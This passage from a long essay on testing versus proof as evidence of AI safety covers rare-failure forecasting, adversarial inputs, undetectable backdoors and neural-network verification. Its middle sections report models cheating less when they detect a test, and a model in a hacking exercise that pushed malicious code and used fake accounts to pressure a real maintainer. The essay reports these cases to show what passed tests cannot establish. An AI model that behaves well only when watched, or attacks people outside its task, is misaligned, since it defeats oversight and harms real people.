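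Jones and colleagues tried the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. For each substance, a language model wrote 100,000 queries. The researchers used between 100 and 1,000 of them to predict the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others, for four versions of Anthropic's Claude models. The predictions were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. When the researchers used 900 queries to predict the risk among 90,000, 86% of the predictions came that close. Underestimates are the dangerous errors here. The method made them 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that extrapolated from the average query.

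They also tested whether changing a model's general instructions would lead it to choose answers that involved seeking power, avoiding shutdown or copying itself elsewhere. The forecasts of the highest probability of such an answer were off by 0.05 on average. A model wrote the questions, which were multiple-choice, so the result may not carry over to agents doing real work.

A factor of ten is a good margin for an event nobody has seen, though it would be wide for most engineering. A developer learns much more from this method than from 3/n, but must also assume that the trend among the worst test queries continues beyond them. The researchers could check that assumption over at most three orders of magnitude, and a service with billions of queries a day would need a longer extrapolation.

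The trend can also be absent. A program that behaves perfectly except when it receives one secret phrase produces no near misses, so the forecast for it would be falsely reassuring. Jones and colleagues assume that the queries in use come from the same distribution as the test queries. They acknowledge that they did not study what happens when this changes, and that real adversaries may adapt.

### When the inputs in use differ from the test inputs

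Every figure in this section so far depends on the assumptions that inputs in use come from the same distribution as the test inputs and that the system behaves in use as it did under test. *Science of Safe AI* (2025), a report on a US National Science Foundation workshop, lists poor relevance to real-world settings among the known weaknesses of testing.

A system can behave differently under test only if something in its input distinguishes the test from real use. If tests were perfectly realistic, both assumptions would therefore hold. It still helps to treat them separately, because changes in what users send can invalidate a bound even for a system that cannot recognize a test.

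A moderate mismatch between the test inputs and the inputs in use weakens the bound by a limited factor. If no input is more than ten times as likely in use as in the tests, the failure rate in use is at most ten times the rate under test, and 10,000 clean tests give a bound of 30/10,000, or 0.3%. It is worse if the tests leave out some kind of input altogether. Suppose one conversation in a thousand is in a language that the suite did not include. The system might fail on all of those, so the bound rises from 0.0003 to about 0.0013, and the ceiling in the earlier example rises from 30,000 failures a day to 130,000. A million further tests in the old languages would barely lower this bound.

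No such correction is possible with an adversary. If a chatbot fails on one input in a trillion, ordinary users may never encounter the failure, and the 3/n bound will be correct for them. But somebody who finds that input can send it every time and get a failure rate of 100%. Attackers look for oddities that ordinary use doesn't produce, such as a strange character that breaks the part of a program that reads its input, or a text so long that it overwrites neighbouring memory. A statistical test measures how the system does across the distribution (the *average case*), while an attacker cares about the input on which it does worst (the *worst case*).

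A system's worst-case performance can be far below its average performance, even when the average is superhuman. KataGo is a Go program that plays better than any human. Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained another program solely to beat it, which won more than 97% of its games against KataGo running at superhuman settings.

The attacker loses to human amateurs, but it beats KataGo by steering the game towards an unusual position in which KataGo's stones form a ring. KataGo fails to detect that the attacker is about to capture them. Human experts can learn the trick and beat the program without a computer's help. KataGo had played a huge number of games against itself during training, but apparently very few that contained such a position.

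After the weakness became public, Tom Tseng and colleagues tested three defences against it in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024). One trained KataGo on hand-made examples of the attack, another trained it over several rounds against new attackers, and the third used a different kind of neural network. Some of these defences stopped the known attacks, but newly trained attackers beat all three. Most of the new attacks were variations on the same ring. Go has fixed rules and a clear winner, so it ought to be one of the easier places to fix such a problem.

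Wang and colleagues could find the flaw by playing against the program, which is a kind of testing, but testing can't always find a flaw. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022), Shafi Goldwasser, Michael Kim and colleagues proved that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, whoever trains a model can plant a flaw in it that no efficient test can find. If a procedure can only send inputs to the original and altered models and look at their outputs, it can't efficiently find even one input on which the two differ.

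### When the system recognises the test

People often behave better when they know somebody is watching. If the person from the opening example sees a recording device on the table, a listener who hears no manipulation learns little about how that person behaves once the device is off. AI models can now often detect similar cues in the text they receive.

Suppose a model recognises a share r of n tests and always behaves well on those, but never mistakes real use for a test. Only the unrecognised tests, about n(1 − r) of them, give information about its behaviour in use, so the upper bound on its failure rate becomes 3/(n(1 − r)). If the model passes 10,000 tests but recognises 99% of them, the bound is 3%, the same as if it had passed 100 tests and recognised none. If it recognises every test, passing them all puts no bound on its failure rate in use.

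A small experiment from November 2026 isolates the effect. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave two of Anthropic's models a task with an easy way to cheat. In some runs, the instructions began with an extra line: "This environment is part of a benchmark that measures agent behaviour." The line cut the cheating rate of Claude Fable 5.2 from 34% to 7%, but that of its predecessor, Fable 5.1, only from 57% to 53%.

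Fable 5.2 also hardly cheated in most of the environments that peralice's group had built to tempt models, but it did cheat on an ordinary programming task that happened to contain exploitable flaws. The post describes a couple of days' work and calls its results very tentative, and a test of one such line in one environment is weak evidence about models in general. But if the numbers are roughly right, an evaluator who announced the test would have measured a fifth of the cheating rate found without the announcement.

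Real tests usually aren't labelled as tests, so the evidence from larger studies is harder to interpret. The most detailed case began with an accident at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (AISI, 2026) describes how Claude Mythos 5, another Anthropic model, attacked real people during a hacking exercise in July 2026. The model was supposed to retrieve data from a simulated network, but it had access to the real internet. It submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to press the project's maintainer to accept it. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) counts unsanctioned actions affecting real people or organisations in nine of the 43 runs.

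In its reasoning, Mythos 5 described the people it was attacking as simulated characters in the exercise. It correctly recognised that it was in a test but wrongly concluded that everybody it met was part of the test.

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, replayed the scene with simulated internet responses. They stopped the model just before it submitted the malicious code and edited the summary of its earlier work, adding up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the exercise. With all 16 included, Mythos 5 continued the attack in every sample. When the researchers added a section explicitly instructing it not to attack, it attacked in 3 of 25 samples.

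The researchers also questioned the model directly at the same point. After about four edits, it usually answered that the attack would harm a real person and was out of bounds, but it kept attacking when it resumed the task. Six of the seven models compared often attacked in situations where, when asked, they said an attack would cause harm. An evaluator who tested these models with a questionnaire would therefore have recorded a series of passes. The gap between the models' answers and their actions varied with the wording of the question, and for some models it was unclear when the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real.

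The exception was Claude Opus 5.5, a newer model that never attacked in these replays. This may be progress, but its reasoning also mentioned more often that somebody might be evaluating its alignment, and models that noticed this generally did not attack. Järviniemi and colleagues think this may explain part of the improvement. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because they recognised the evaluation. The clean results fit either explanation. The researchers left out the replay results for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra entirely, because the model recognised the simulation too often for them to trust any conclusion.

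This seems to be a general trend. AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026) reports that OpenAI has observed it in its own newer models, and that inconsistent data or unrealistic tool responses can reveal that a model is being tested. In its work on whether models sabotage safety research, AISI also warns that a model may behave differently when it recognises an evaluation, making the results less reliable.

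A model capable of sabotage could also pass a test without recognising it as one. After finding no sabotage by three earlier Claude models, AISI cautioned that a sophisticated model might attempt sabotage only when confident of success. Evaluators cannot easily give such a model a convincing opportunity without taking a real risk.

Failed tests keep much more of their value as evidence than passed tests do. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating a model's attack on a simulated person as important evidence, even if the model correctly said that the person was simulated and so arguably did nothing wrong, because some models also describe their surroundings as a simulation when they are in real use. Mythos 5 did so in July, when the maintainer was real.

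### Where testing works well

Testing is still a useful way to find faults. A failed test reveals a real fault, whatever distribution the test came from, and common faults turn up quickly. About 3,000 random tests have a 95% chance of exposing a fault that affects one run in a thousand. Faults that affect many ordinary users are by definition common in ordinary use, so a modest suite of realistic tests catches most of the faults that would annoy or hurt them.

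*Testing v. informal reasoning*, an essay by an engineer who worked on processor design and testing, argues against people who quote Dijkstra to belittle testing. The engineer contends that modern processors are too complicated for anyone to reason informally about whether they are correct. The engineer's company relied mainly on tests, and the engineer can recall only two bugs in seven and a half years that customers found first. Only one of them, a logical error in the cache memory, was the kind of bug that software testing looks for. The other was a manufacturing defect.

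The essay also argues that a test in one state can be informative about neighbouring states, because faults seem to cluster. The fuzzing tool Csmith generates random programs to test compilers. When one of these programs triggers a bug, engineers usually trim it to the smallest program that still triggers the bug, and they often find a series of other bugs in the process.

This record is one engineer's recollection of one company, and it leaves out bugs that customers never noticed. It is still remarkable for a product with more possible states than anybody could test. It also comes from customers who were running their programs and mostly not searching for inputs that would break the chip.

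The statistical bounds are correct when their assumptions hold, and sometimes an evaluator can arrange for them to hold, for example by letting the system work normally and then picking past conversations at random for inspection. The inputs then come from real use, and the system can't behave better for the inspected conversations because nobody chooses them until after they take place. If 10,000 conversations picked this way from last month's traffic are all free of manipulation, and the inspectors would have recognised it, then with 95% confidence at most 0.03% of last month's conversations contained any.

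That bound covers last month only, and any victims have already been manipulated by the time the inspector reads the transcript. Users may send different things next month, especially if one of them has found a new attack. A developer can reduce the harm by starting with a small group of users and expanding slowly. Jones and colleagues also suggest tracking the highest elicitation probability during use as a warning that a failure is getting closer. This is often enough for failures that are tolerable in small numbers, but not for a failure that must never happen, since the sample can only include it after it has happened.

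## How a finite proof covers every case

A proof starts from something all the inputs have in common, such as a fact that every step of the program preserves. It therefore doesn't need a separate argument for each input, and it can be short even when there are infinitely many.

### Invariants

A counter starts at 0 and has two buttons, one that adds 4 and one that subtracts 6. An input is a series of presses, and the claim is that the counter never shows 7.

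Suppose a counter starts at 0 and has two buttons, one that adds 4 and one that subtracts 6. There are 2⁵⁰, or about 10¹⁵, different series of fifty presses. Testing whether any of them reaches 7 would take 13 days at a billion series per second, and all longer series would remain untested. A one-line proof shows that no series of any length reaches 7, because 0 is even, adding 4 or subtracting 6 keeps an even number even, and 7 is odd.

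"The counter is even" is an invariant because it is true at the start and every step preserves it. Kang and Kim explain that to prove a safety property, an invariant must also rule out any violation of that property. Each of these three conditions is about a single state or a single step, so a person can check it by reading the code. Induction then extends the result to runs of any length. The counter is even after zero presses, and if it is even after k presses, it is even after k + 1. It is therefore even after one press, after two, and so on.

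The hard part is usually finding the invariant. The obvious candidate here is the claim itself, "the counter is not 7", which is true but too weak. It holds at the start and excludes the violation, but a step doesn't always preserve it, because adding 4 to 3 gives 7. The counter never reaches 3, but "not 7" doesn't rule out 3, so the proof needs a stronger invariant. If the claim were that the counter never shows 8, no invariant would work, because two presses of the first button reach 8.

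Because the order of the presses doesn't affect the total, a tester could cover every series of up to fifty presses with at most 1,326 runs, one for each combination of button counts, instead of 10¹⁵. But this shortcut depends on first proving that order doesn't matter, and it still doesn't cover longer series.

### Bounds and case splits

Invariants suit systems that run for many steps. For a formula that a computer evaluates once, it is often easier to prove a bound on the output. Many neural networks consist largely of units that use the function ReLU (short for "rectified linear unit"), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into 0:

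ReLU(z) = z if z ≥ 0, and 0 otherwise.

Two such units are enough for an example:

f(x) = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 0.5)

The claim is that f(x) never exceeds 0.6 for any x from 0 to 1. There are infinitely many such x, so nobody can test them all. The simplest way to bound f is to calculate with ranges instead of single numbers:

1. x lies between 0 and 1, so ReLU(x) does too.
2. x − 0.5 lies between −0.5 and 0.5, so ReLU(x − 0.5) lies between 0 and 0.5.
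3. f(x) therefore lies between 0 − 0.5 = −0.5 and 1 − 0 = 1.

The upper bound of 1 is correct but too loose to settle whether f stays below 0.6. It is loose because it combines the largest value of ReLU(x), which requires x = 1, with the smallest value of ReLU(x − 0.5), which requires x to be at most 0.5, and no single x meets both conditions.

The remedy is to split the inputs at 0.5, where the second ReLU changes its behaviour:

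- If x is between 0 and 0.5, the second ReLU gives 0, so f(x) = x, which is at most 0.5.
- If x is between 0.5 and 1, both ReLUs leave their inputs unchanged, so f(x) = x − (x − 0.5) = 0.5.

Every x belongs to one of these cases, so f never exceeds 0.5, and the claim is proved.

The upper half needs the algebra. Using ranges alone still gives a bound of 1 there, because the calculation ignores the fact that both terms contain the same x. Cutting the upper half into smaller pieces would tighten the bound without algebra. On a piece of width w the bound is 0.5 + w, so five pieces of width 0.1 are enough to prove the limit of 0.6, while a limit of 0.501 would take 500 pieces. It is also true that f never exceeds 0.5, but no finite number of pieces would prove it this way.

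Programs that verify neural networks automate this procedure, which is called *branch and bound*. They calculate a bound, and if it is inconclusive, they split the problem and try again on each part. *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (2025) describes splitting either the inputs or the ReLUs, and favors the ReLUs when the input consists of many numbers, as an image does. *Learning to Split* (2025) explains that once the verifier has fixed whether each ReLU passes its input or gives 0, the whole network reduces to a single linear formula, which is easy to check. A network with N ReLUs has at most 2ᴺ combinations of these settings, so the search must end, although it may take far too long for a large network.

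Better bounds reduce the need to split. *Counterexample Guided Branching via Directional Relaxation Analysis in Complete Neural Network Verification* (2026) describes a method that replaces a ReLU with straight lines above and below it. The lower line is αz, and the verifier can choose any α from 0 to 1 because ReLU(z) ≥ αz for all of them. In the example this gives f(x) ≤ x − α(x − 0.5). With α = 0 the bound is 1 again, but with α = 1 it is 0.5 for every x, without a split. In larger networks the straight lines usually leave some error, and splitting removes it.

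The range method is sound because the true output always lies inside the calculated range. *Interval Universal Approximation for Neural Networks* (2020) states this as a theorem for neural networks in general. But the method isn't complete, because it could not prove the true claim about 0.6. Splitting on the ReLUs and solving each linear case exactly is both sound and complete for claims like this one.

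| Claim about f for x from 0 to 1 | Ranges only | After splitting at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Never exceeds 1.1 | Proved | No split needed |
| Never exceeds 0.6 | Undecided | Proved |
| Never exceeds 0.4 | Undecided | Refuted by x = 0.7, where f is 0.5 |

The range method gives the same answer for 0.6, where the claim is true, as for 0.4, where it is false, so a failed proof attempt is not a counterexample. The textbook *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) gives the same warning about all methods that overestimate what a network can do. When one of them fails to prove a property, the failure does not show whether the property holds. An evaluator who reads that a verifier "could not confirm" a property should check whether it found an input that violates the property or only failed to find a proof.

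### Tests that finish a proof

The claim about f can also be proved mostly by testing. When x changes, each of the two ReLU terms moves in the same direction as x and by no more than x does, so their difference can't change faster than x. Testing f at 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1 gives 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.5. Every other input is within 0.1 of a tested one, so f is at most 0.5 + 0.1 = 0.6 everywhere. The proof needs the limit on the rate of change because the six tests alone don't rule out a tall spike between 0.4 and 0.6.

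Polynomials are the classic case. If two polynomials of degree at most d agree at d + 1 different points, they are equal everywhere. Their difference also has degree at most d, and it is zero at those d + 1 points. A polynomial of degree at most d that isn't zero everywhere has at most d zeros, so the difference must be zero everywhere.

Suppose a program should compute x³ − x, and its code multiplies (x − 1), x and (x + 1). Both expressions are polynomials of degree 3, so if they agree at four points, they agree on every number. They do agree at 0, 1, 2 and 3, where both give 0, 0, 6 and 24. But someone has to read the code to establish the degree, because a program that computed x³ − x + x(x − 1)(x − 2)(x − 3) would pass the same four tests and give 84 instead of 60 at x = 4.

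Testing at too few points can miss an error even in a simple formula. In the comments on *Proofs from Tests*, a blog post by the computer scientist John Regehr, a reader describes a function that should double its input but adds 2 to it instead. A test at x = 2 gives the correct answer, 4. Both formulas have degree 1, so a test at any second point would have exposed the error.

The same approach works for some programs that call themselves. Geller (1976), in *Test Data as an Aid in Proving Program Correctness*, applies it to a well-known puzzle function on whole numbers:

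F(x) = x − 10 if x ≥ 101, and F(F(x + 11)) otherwise.

The goal is to prove that F(x) = 91 for every x up to 101. Running the program on the eleven numbers from 91 to 101 gives 91 each time. For a smaller number such as 70, the definition gives F(70) = F(F(81)) = F(F(F(92))). Since F(92) and F(91) both returned 91 in the tests, F(70) is also 91. Repeatedly adding 11 to any number below 91 eventually lands on one of the eleven tested numbers, because a step of 11 can't jump over eleven consecutive numbers. Induction therefore extends the test results to the infinitely many smaller numbers, though Geller notes that the tests alone would not have been enough.

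In *Verification by Testing for Recursive Program Schemes* (2000), Le Métayer, Nicolas and Ridoux extend the idea to whole families of such programs. They call a set of inputs *complete* for a family if any two different functions in the family give different outputs on at least one of those inputs. In one example, they prove that a program that reverses lists always returns a list as long as its input. They derive a simpler function that tracks only the lengths, and identify the family it belongs to. The lengths 0, 1, 2 and 3 are a complete set for that family, so testing one list of each length proves the claim for lists of every length. The tests do not prove that the program puts the items in the right order.

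Sorting networks show how much a theorem of this kind can save. A *comparator* compares the numbers in two positions and swaps them if they are in the wrong order. A *sorting network* is a series of comparators, fixed in advance, that puts every input into ascending order. For three numbers, one can compare positions 1 and 2, then 2 and 3, then 1 and 2 again. Here is what that network does to every unsorted sequence of three zeros and ones:

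| Input | After comparing 1 and 2 | After comparing 2 and 3 | After comparing 1 and 2 again |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 1 0 | 0 1 0 | 0 0 1 | 0 0 1 |
| 1 0 0 | 0 1 0 | 0 0 1 | 0 0 1 |
| 1 0 1 | 0 1 1 | 0 1 1 | 0 1 1 |
| 1 1 0 | 1 1 0 | 1 0 1 | 0 1 1 |

The other four sequences of zeros and ones are already sorted, and a comparator never changes a sorted sequence. By a theorem called the *zero-one principle*, these four tests prove that the network sorts any three numbers.

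*Sorting Networks* (Har-Peled, 2023) proves the principle by turning any failure into a failure on zeros and ones. Suppose a network wrongly puts an 8 before a 5, and we run it again with every input number up to 5 replaced by 0 and every larger number replaced by 1. If a comparator receives a 0 and a 1, it puts them in the same order as the original numbers. If it receives two equal digits, a swap makes no difference. So each position holds the replacement for the number it held in the first run, and the output has a 1 (from the 8) before a 0 (from the 5). A network that fails on any input therefore also fails on some sequence of zeros and ones.

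Ten different numbers can be ordered in 3,628,800 ways, but there are only 2¹⁰ = 1,024 sequences of zeros and ones of length ten. A ten-input sorting network with 29 comparators has been known since 1969. Codish, Cruz-Filipe and colleagues (2014) proved in *Twenty-Five Comparators is Optimal when Sorting Nine Inputs (and Twenty-Nine for Ten)* that no ten-input sorting network has fewer comparators.

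Eleven of the 1,024 sequences are already sorted, which leaves 1,013 to test. All of these tests are necessary because, for each sequence, there is a network that fails on it but sorts every other sequence of zeros and ones, as Parberry explains in *On the Computational Complexity of Optimal Sorting Network Verification*.

The principle applies only because comparators only compare and swap. An ordinary sorting program could be written to do nothing if the input includes the number 17, and it would pass all 1,024 tests and still be wrong. Nobody has proved a comparable theorem about people's conversations.

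### No general method finds enough tests

These successes raised hopes of a general rule for choosing tests. In 1975, Goodenough and Gerhart proved what later writers called the fundamental theorem of testing, in *Toward a theory of test data selection*. The theorem concerns rules for choosing test sets, such as "run every line of the program at least once". Suppose a program either passes every test set a rule allows or fails every one, and any error in the program would make it fail at least one. Then passing any one of the sets proves the program correct.

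Howden (1976), in *Reliability of the Path Analysis Testing Strategy*, calls a set of tests reliable for a program if it reveals an error whenever the program is incorrect. Every program has a small reliable set, because a single failing input is enough for an incorrect program and any set is reliable for a correct one. But Howden proved that no procedure can find a reliable set for every program.

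A procedure that could find a finite, reliable set of tests for any program and specification would solve the halting problem. For any program M, let B be a program that takes a whole number n and returns 1 if M stops within n steps and 0 otherwise. If the specification is that B always returns 0, then B is correct exactly when M runs forever, so running the tests for B would show whether M ever stops.

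Howden's theorem doesn't affect the polynomials or the sorting networks, because the programs in those cases are restricted in advance. The restriction can be as simple as requiring the programs to belong to a known finite set. *Finiteness and Bounds of Complete Test Point Sets for Program Verification* (1976) proves that some finite set of tests then settles whether two of those programs are equivalent. The expected number of tests grows no faster than the logarithm of the number of programs in the set.

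*Software Unit Test Coverage and Adequacy* (Zhu, Hall and May, 1997) reports that the focus of research on general software seems to have shifted from ideal rules to practical approximations, such as measuring what share of a program's statements the tests run. Passing tests that run every statement is still weak evidence that a program is correct. For example, the single test at x = 2 runs every line of the faulty doubling function, and the function passes.

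### Exhaustive tests and the machine

Regehr argues in *Exhaustive Testing is Not a Proof of Correctness* that even when there are few enough inputs to test them all, passing every test does not prove a program correct. Regehr wrote a function in the programming language C that was supposed to return its input unchanged for whole numbers from −5 to 5, but left its body empty. It passed all 11 tests. When Regehr compiled the same code with optimisation turned on, it returned 1,322,972,520 for −5 and 17 for 5. C does not define what such a function returns, and the unoptimised version happened to return the right numbers.

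So the tests had not proved the C program correct. Nor had they necessarily proved the compiled version correct, because a compiled program can pass every test by relying on a fault in the processor, then fail on a processor without it. A claim about the whole computer has to allow for known bugs in the hardware and operating system, and for stray particles that may one day corrupt a result. Regehr's point is that tests examine a physical object, whereas a mathematical proof is about an abstraction.

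Proving a property of a program requires a *formal semantics*, a mathematical definition of what every instruction does. Given this and a specification, one can work out the program's result for each input from the definitions and show that it is the required one. Together, these results form a proof, which holds for the real machine only as far as the definitions describe that machine correctly.

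One reader of the post objected that checking every case is a valid method of proof, provided that the semantics match the tested system and the checks match the specification. That seems right, and it leaves little disagreement, since Regehr wants the same two conditions made explicit. Both conditions also matter for the shorter proofs. The theorem about polynomials assumes exact arithmetic, but 64-bit whole numbers usually wrap around to 0 when they reach 2⁶⁴. With such numbers, the formula 2⁶³ × x has degree 1 and agrees with the constant 0 at two points, x = 0 and x = 2, but differs from it at x = 1.

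A proof made of individual cases can be very long, so Regehr suggests grouping the cases. Regehr's example is a function that adds two whole numbers from −2 to 1 and keeps the result within the same range. The 16 possible inputs fall into three groups. For one input the sum is too large and the function returns 1, for three it is too small and the function returns −2, and for the other twelve the function returns the sum. Regehr hoped that software could expand one test from each group into an argument about the whole group, but did not know whether this was possible.

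That argument takes three lines, one per group, showing that the code returns what the specification requires. It also works for ranges other than −2 to 1, as long as the sum doesn't overflow. For pairs of 32-bit numbers, the same three lines replace 2⁶⁴ tests.

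## Why a proof can be much harder than a test, and when it is easier

A three-line proof can replace 2⁶⁴ tests of an adding function because the function's inputs fall into three groups and someone recognized this. Some systems have no such convenient structure, so every proof about them may be very long. Others have a short proof that nobody has found. Complexity theory, the study of how much time and memory problems require, deals mainly with systems that may have no short proof, and it ranks an evaluator's questions from easy to infeasible.

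### A ladder of difficulty

Running a network on one input takes little computation. One example comes from a prototype of ACAS Xu, a system that helps unmanned aircraft avoid collisions. Each of the prototype's networks reads five numbers describing an encounter with another aircraft and scores five possible pieces of advice, such as "strong right". It has about 13,000 parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), so one run takes roughly 13,000 multiplications, which a laptop can do in far less than a millisecond. A network with twice as many parameters takes about twice as long. The class *P* consists of the yes-or-no questions that some algorithm always answers in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size.

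It is harder to find out whether *any* input in a given region makes the network fail than to test a single input. A "yes" is still easy to check, because anybody can run the network on the failing input. *NP* is the class of questions for which every "yes" has a certificate, a short piece of evidence like this input that a computer can check in polynomial time. Finding the certificate may take much longer than checking it. A question in NP is *NP-complete* if fast procedures can translate every other question in NP into it. A fast algorithm for one NP-complete question would therefore give a fast algorithm for every question in NP. Nobody knows whether such an algorithm exists. This is the P versus NP problem.

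Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, showed that the question about failing inputs is NP-complete for ReLU networks. Their argument translates 3-SAT, the standard NP-complete problem, into a question about a network. A 3-SAT formula is a list of clauses, each of which joins three parts with "or", for example:

(a or b or c) and (not a or not b or c)

The problem is to find out whether some choice of true and false for the variables makes every clause true. The translation works like this:

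1. Each variable becomes an input to the network, with 1 for true and 0 for false. "Not a" becomes 1 − a.
2. Each clause becomes a unit that computes y = 1 − ReLU(1 − s), where s is the sum of the clause's three parts. If at least one part is true, s is 1 or more, so the ReLU gives 0 and y is 1. If all three are false, s is 0 and so is y.
3. The network adds up the y values. The "failure" is an output equal to the number of clauses.

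With a = 1, b = 0 and c = 0, both clauses in the example give 1, so the output is 2 and the network fails. With a = 1, b = 1 and c = 0, the second clause gives 0, so the output is only 1. The network has a failing input exactly when the formula is satisfiable, so a verifier that was fast on every network would also solve 3-SAT quickly.

However, a network's inputs can be any numbers between 0 and 1. Setting every variable to 0.5 makes s = 1.5 in every clause, which satisfies them all even though 0.5 represents neither true nor false. Katz and colleagues add two more ReLUs per variable to exclude such values, but their published condition still allows 0.5. If the specification also requires x − ReLU(2x − 1) = 0 for each variable x, only 0 and 1 remain, and the theorem still holds.

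The annual competition for neural network verifiers uses this kind of translation to catch faulty tools. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes 100 networks that encode random 3-SAT formulas. Half of the formulas have a solution and half do not, and the organisers know the right answer for each in advance.

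A network is safe in a region if no input there makes it fail, so a "yes" to whether it is safe is a "no" to whether a failing input exists. *coNP* is the class of questions for which every "no" has a short certificate, and deciding whether a ReLU network is safe in a region is coNP-complete. The certificate for a "no" is a failing input. A verifier can support a "yes" by recording how it split the problem and which bound settled each part, but for a network with N ReLUs this record may cover up to 2ᴺ parts. If every safe network had a short certificate of safety, NP and coNP would be the same class. Most complexity theorists doubt that they are, but nobody has proved it either way.

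The asymmetry between "exists" and "for all" can also make a proof much more work than a test. The person in the opening example needs to read only one manipulative conversation to show that manipulation happens, but to prove that it never happens, they would have to rule out every listener and every argument that might lead to such a conversation.

Many systems also keep running instead of answering once. Deciding whether a program with n bits of memory ever reaches a forbidden state is complete for *PSPACE*, the class of questions that an algorithm can answer with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. PSPACE contains both NP and coNP.

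Even a failure may have no short certificate here. Suppose a program adds one to a 300-bit counter at each step and does the forbidden thing when every bit is 1. The program is unsafe, but confirming this by running it takes about 2 × 10⁹⁰ steps. Anyone who reads the code can see the problem at once because counting is so regular, but a more tangled program may have no such shortcut. If every unsafe program of this kind had a certificate that was quick to check, NP would equal PSPACE. The two would also be equal if every safe program had one.

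| Question | Difficulty | Evidence that is always quick to check |
|---|---|---|
| Does the network fail on this input? | In P | The run itself |
| Does a ReLU network fail on some input in a region? | NP-complete | For "yes", a failing input |
| Does a ReLU network pass on every input in a region? | coNP-complete | For "no", a failing input |
| Does a program with n bits of memory ever fail, over any number of steps? | PSPACE-complete | None known for either answer |

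With unlimited memory, the question in the last row becomes undecidable, as an earlier section showed.

These classifications describe the worst case over all networks or programs, but a particular network can be much easier to verify. Katz and colleagues tested their verifier on 45 ACAS Xu networks with 300 ReLUs each, so each network has 2³⁰⁰ combinations of ReLU settings. One property was that the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a fixed limit whenever the other aircraft is far away and much slower. The verifier proved it for 41 of the networks, using an average of about 37,000 splits per network, and timed out on the other four. In many experiments, fixing about a tenth of the ReLUs settled all the rest.

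The 41 proofs still took four and a half days of computing, or about 2.7 hours each. The time also rose steeply with the size of the region. At one test point, the verifier took 6 seconds to prove that changing each input by up to 0.01 would not change the network's advice. For changes of up to 0.1, it took four hours.

### The refuted hypothesis

NP-completeness does not determine how long the worst cases take. To argue that they take exponential time, researchers assumed the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), which Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi introduced in 1999. The hypothesis is that, for some constant c > 0, every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least 2ᶜⁿ steps on the hardest formulas with n variables. If the hypothesis is true, the translation above implies that the worst-case time to verify a ReLU network must grow exponentially with the number of ReLUs.

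OpenAI refuted the hypothesis in October 2026 with an algorithm that AI found. Lance Fortnow, a complexity theorist, explains the result in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). The algorithm takes 2 to the power of C × n × (log log n)/√(log n) steps, apart from a polynomial factor, for some constant C. The fraction shrinks towards zero as n grows, so the exponent eventually falls below any fixed share of n. An internal Claude model found another refutation, which Anthropic's *A 2ᵒ⁽ⁿ⁾ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) presents with a proof formalised in Lean.

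Results that assumed ETH have therefore lost their support, including the exponential lower bound for verifying networks. They may still be true, but they would need a different proof. NP-completeness is unaffected, because it depends only on translations between problems. P versus NP is still open, because the new running time is far above any polynomial. Fortnow also points out that the algorithm gives no improvement on problems such as Travelling Salesman, because translating them into 3-SAT creates too many extra variables.

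Neural network verification has much the same problem. Turning a question about a network into a 3-SAT formula requires encoding the network's arithmetic in true-or-false variables, with many variables for every weight. An ACAS Xu network has 13,000 parameters but only 300 ReLUs, so the formula would have hundreds of thousands of variables, while trying every combination of ReLU settings requires checking at most 2³⁰⁰ cases. Even a 3-SAT algorithm with a slightly smaller exponent than brute force would likely take far more steps on that formula.

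The reduction is also very small at realistic sizes. With logarithms to base 2 and C = 1, the fraction in the exponent is 0.97 for a million variables. It falls to 0.5 only at 2²⁵⁶ (about 10⁷⁷) variables, far more than any computer could store.

In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider calculated from OpenAI's own parameters that the algorithm remains an exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, so verifiers gain nothing by running it. Somebody may find a version that helps at realistic sizes. The latest competition results could not reflect one, because they date from July 2026, three months before the refutation.

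The performance of practical tools has never depended much on the worst case. NeuralSAT, one of the competition's entrants, borrows a technique from 3-SAT solvers that uses each failed guess to rule out other guesses that would fail for the same reason.

### What verifiers can handle now

In the main track of VNN-COMP 2026, the organisers gave the tools 3,373 problems, each consisting of a network, a property and a time limit. The limits averaged a little over two minutes. The winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 problems (94%) on a machine with a single graphics processor. It proved the property in 1,982 and found a counterexample in the other 1,182. Vibecheck came second, solving 3,108. Two researchers at Stony Brook University created it in two months using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent.

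The 94% is not an estimate of how often a verifier would succeed on a network from industry, because the people who propose the problems adapt them to the tools. For example, the proposers of an object-detection benchmark replaced most of the original network with a much smaller one. These are some of the networks that Ladner and colleagues list:

| Network | Parameters | Property to prove |
|---|---|---|
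| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million | Small changes to between one and all 150,528 pixel values do not change the label |
| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5 to 3.8 million | Small changes to any of 3,072 colour values do not change the label |
| Two small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | The same, for changes of at most 1/255 |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | No wrong advice in a stated range of encounters |
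| Safety certificates for controllers | 1,000 to 4,000 | A safe state leads only to safe states, throughout a bounded space |

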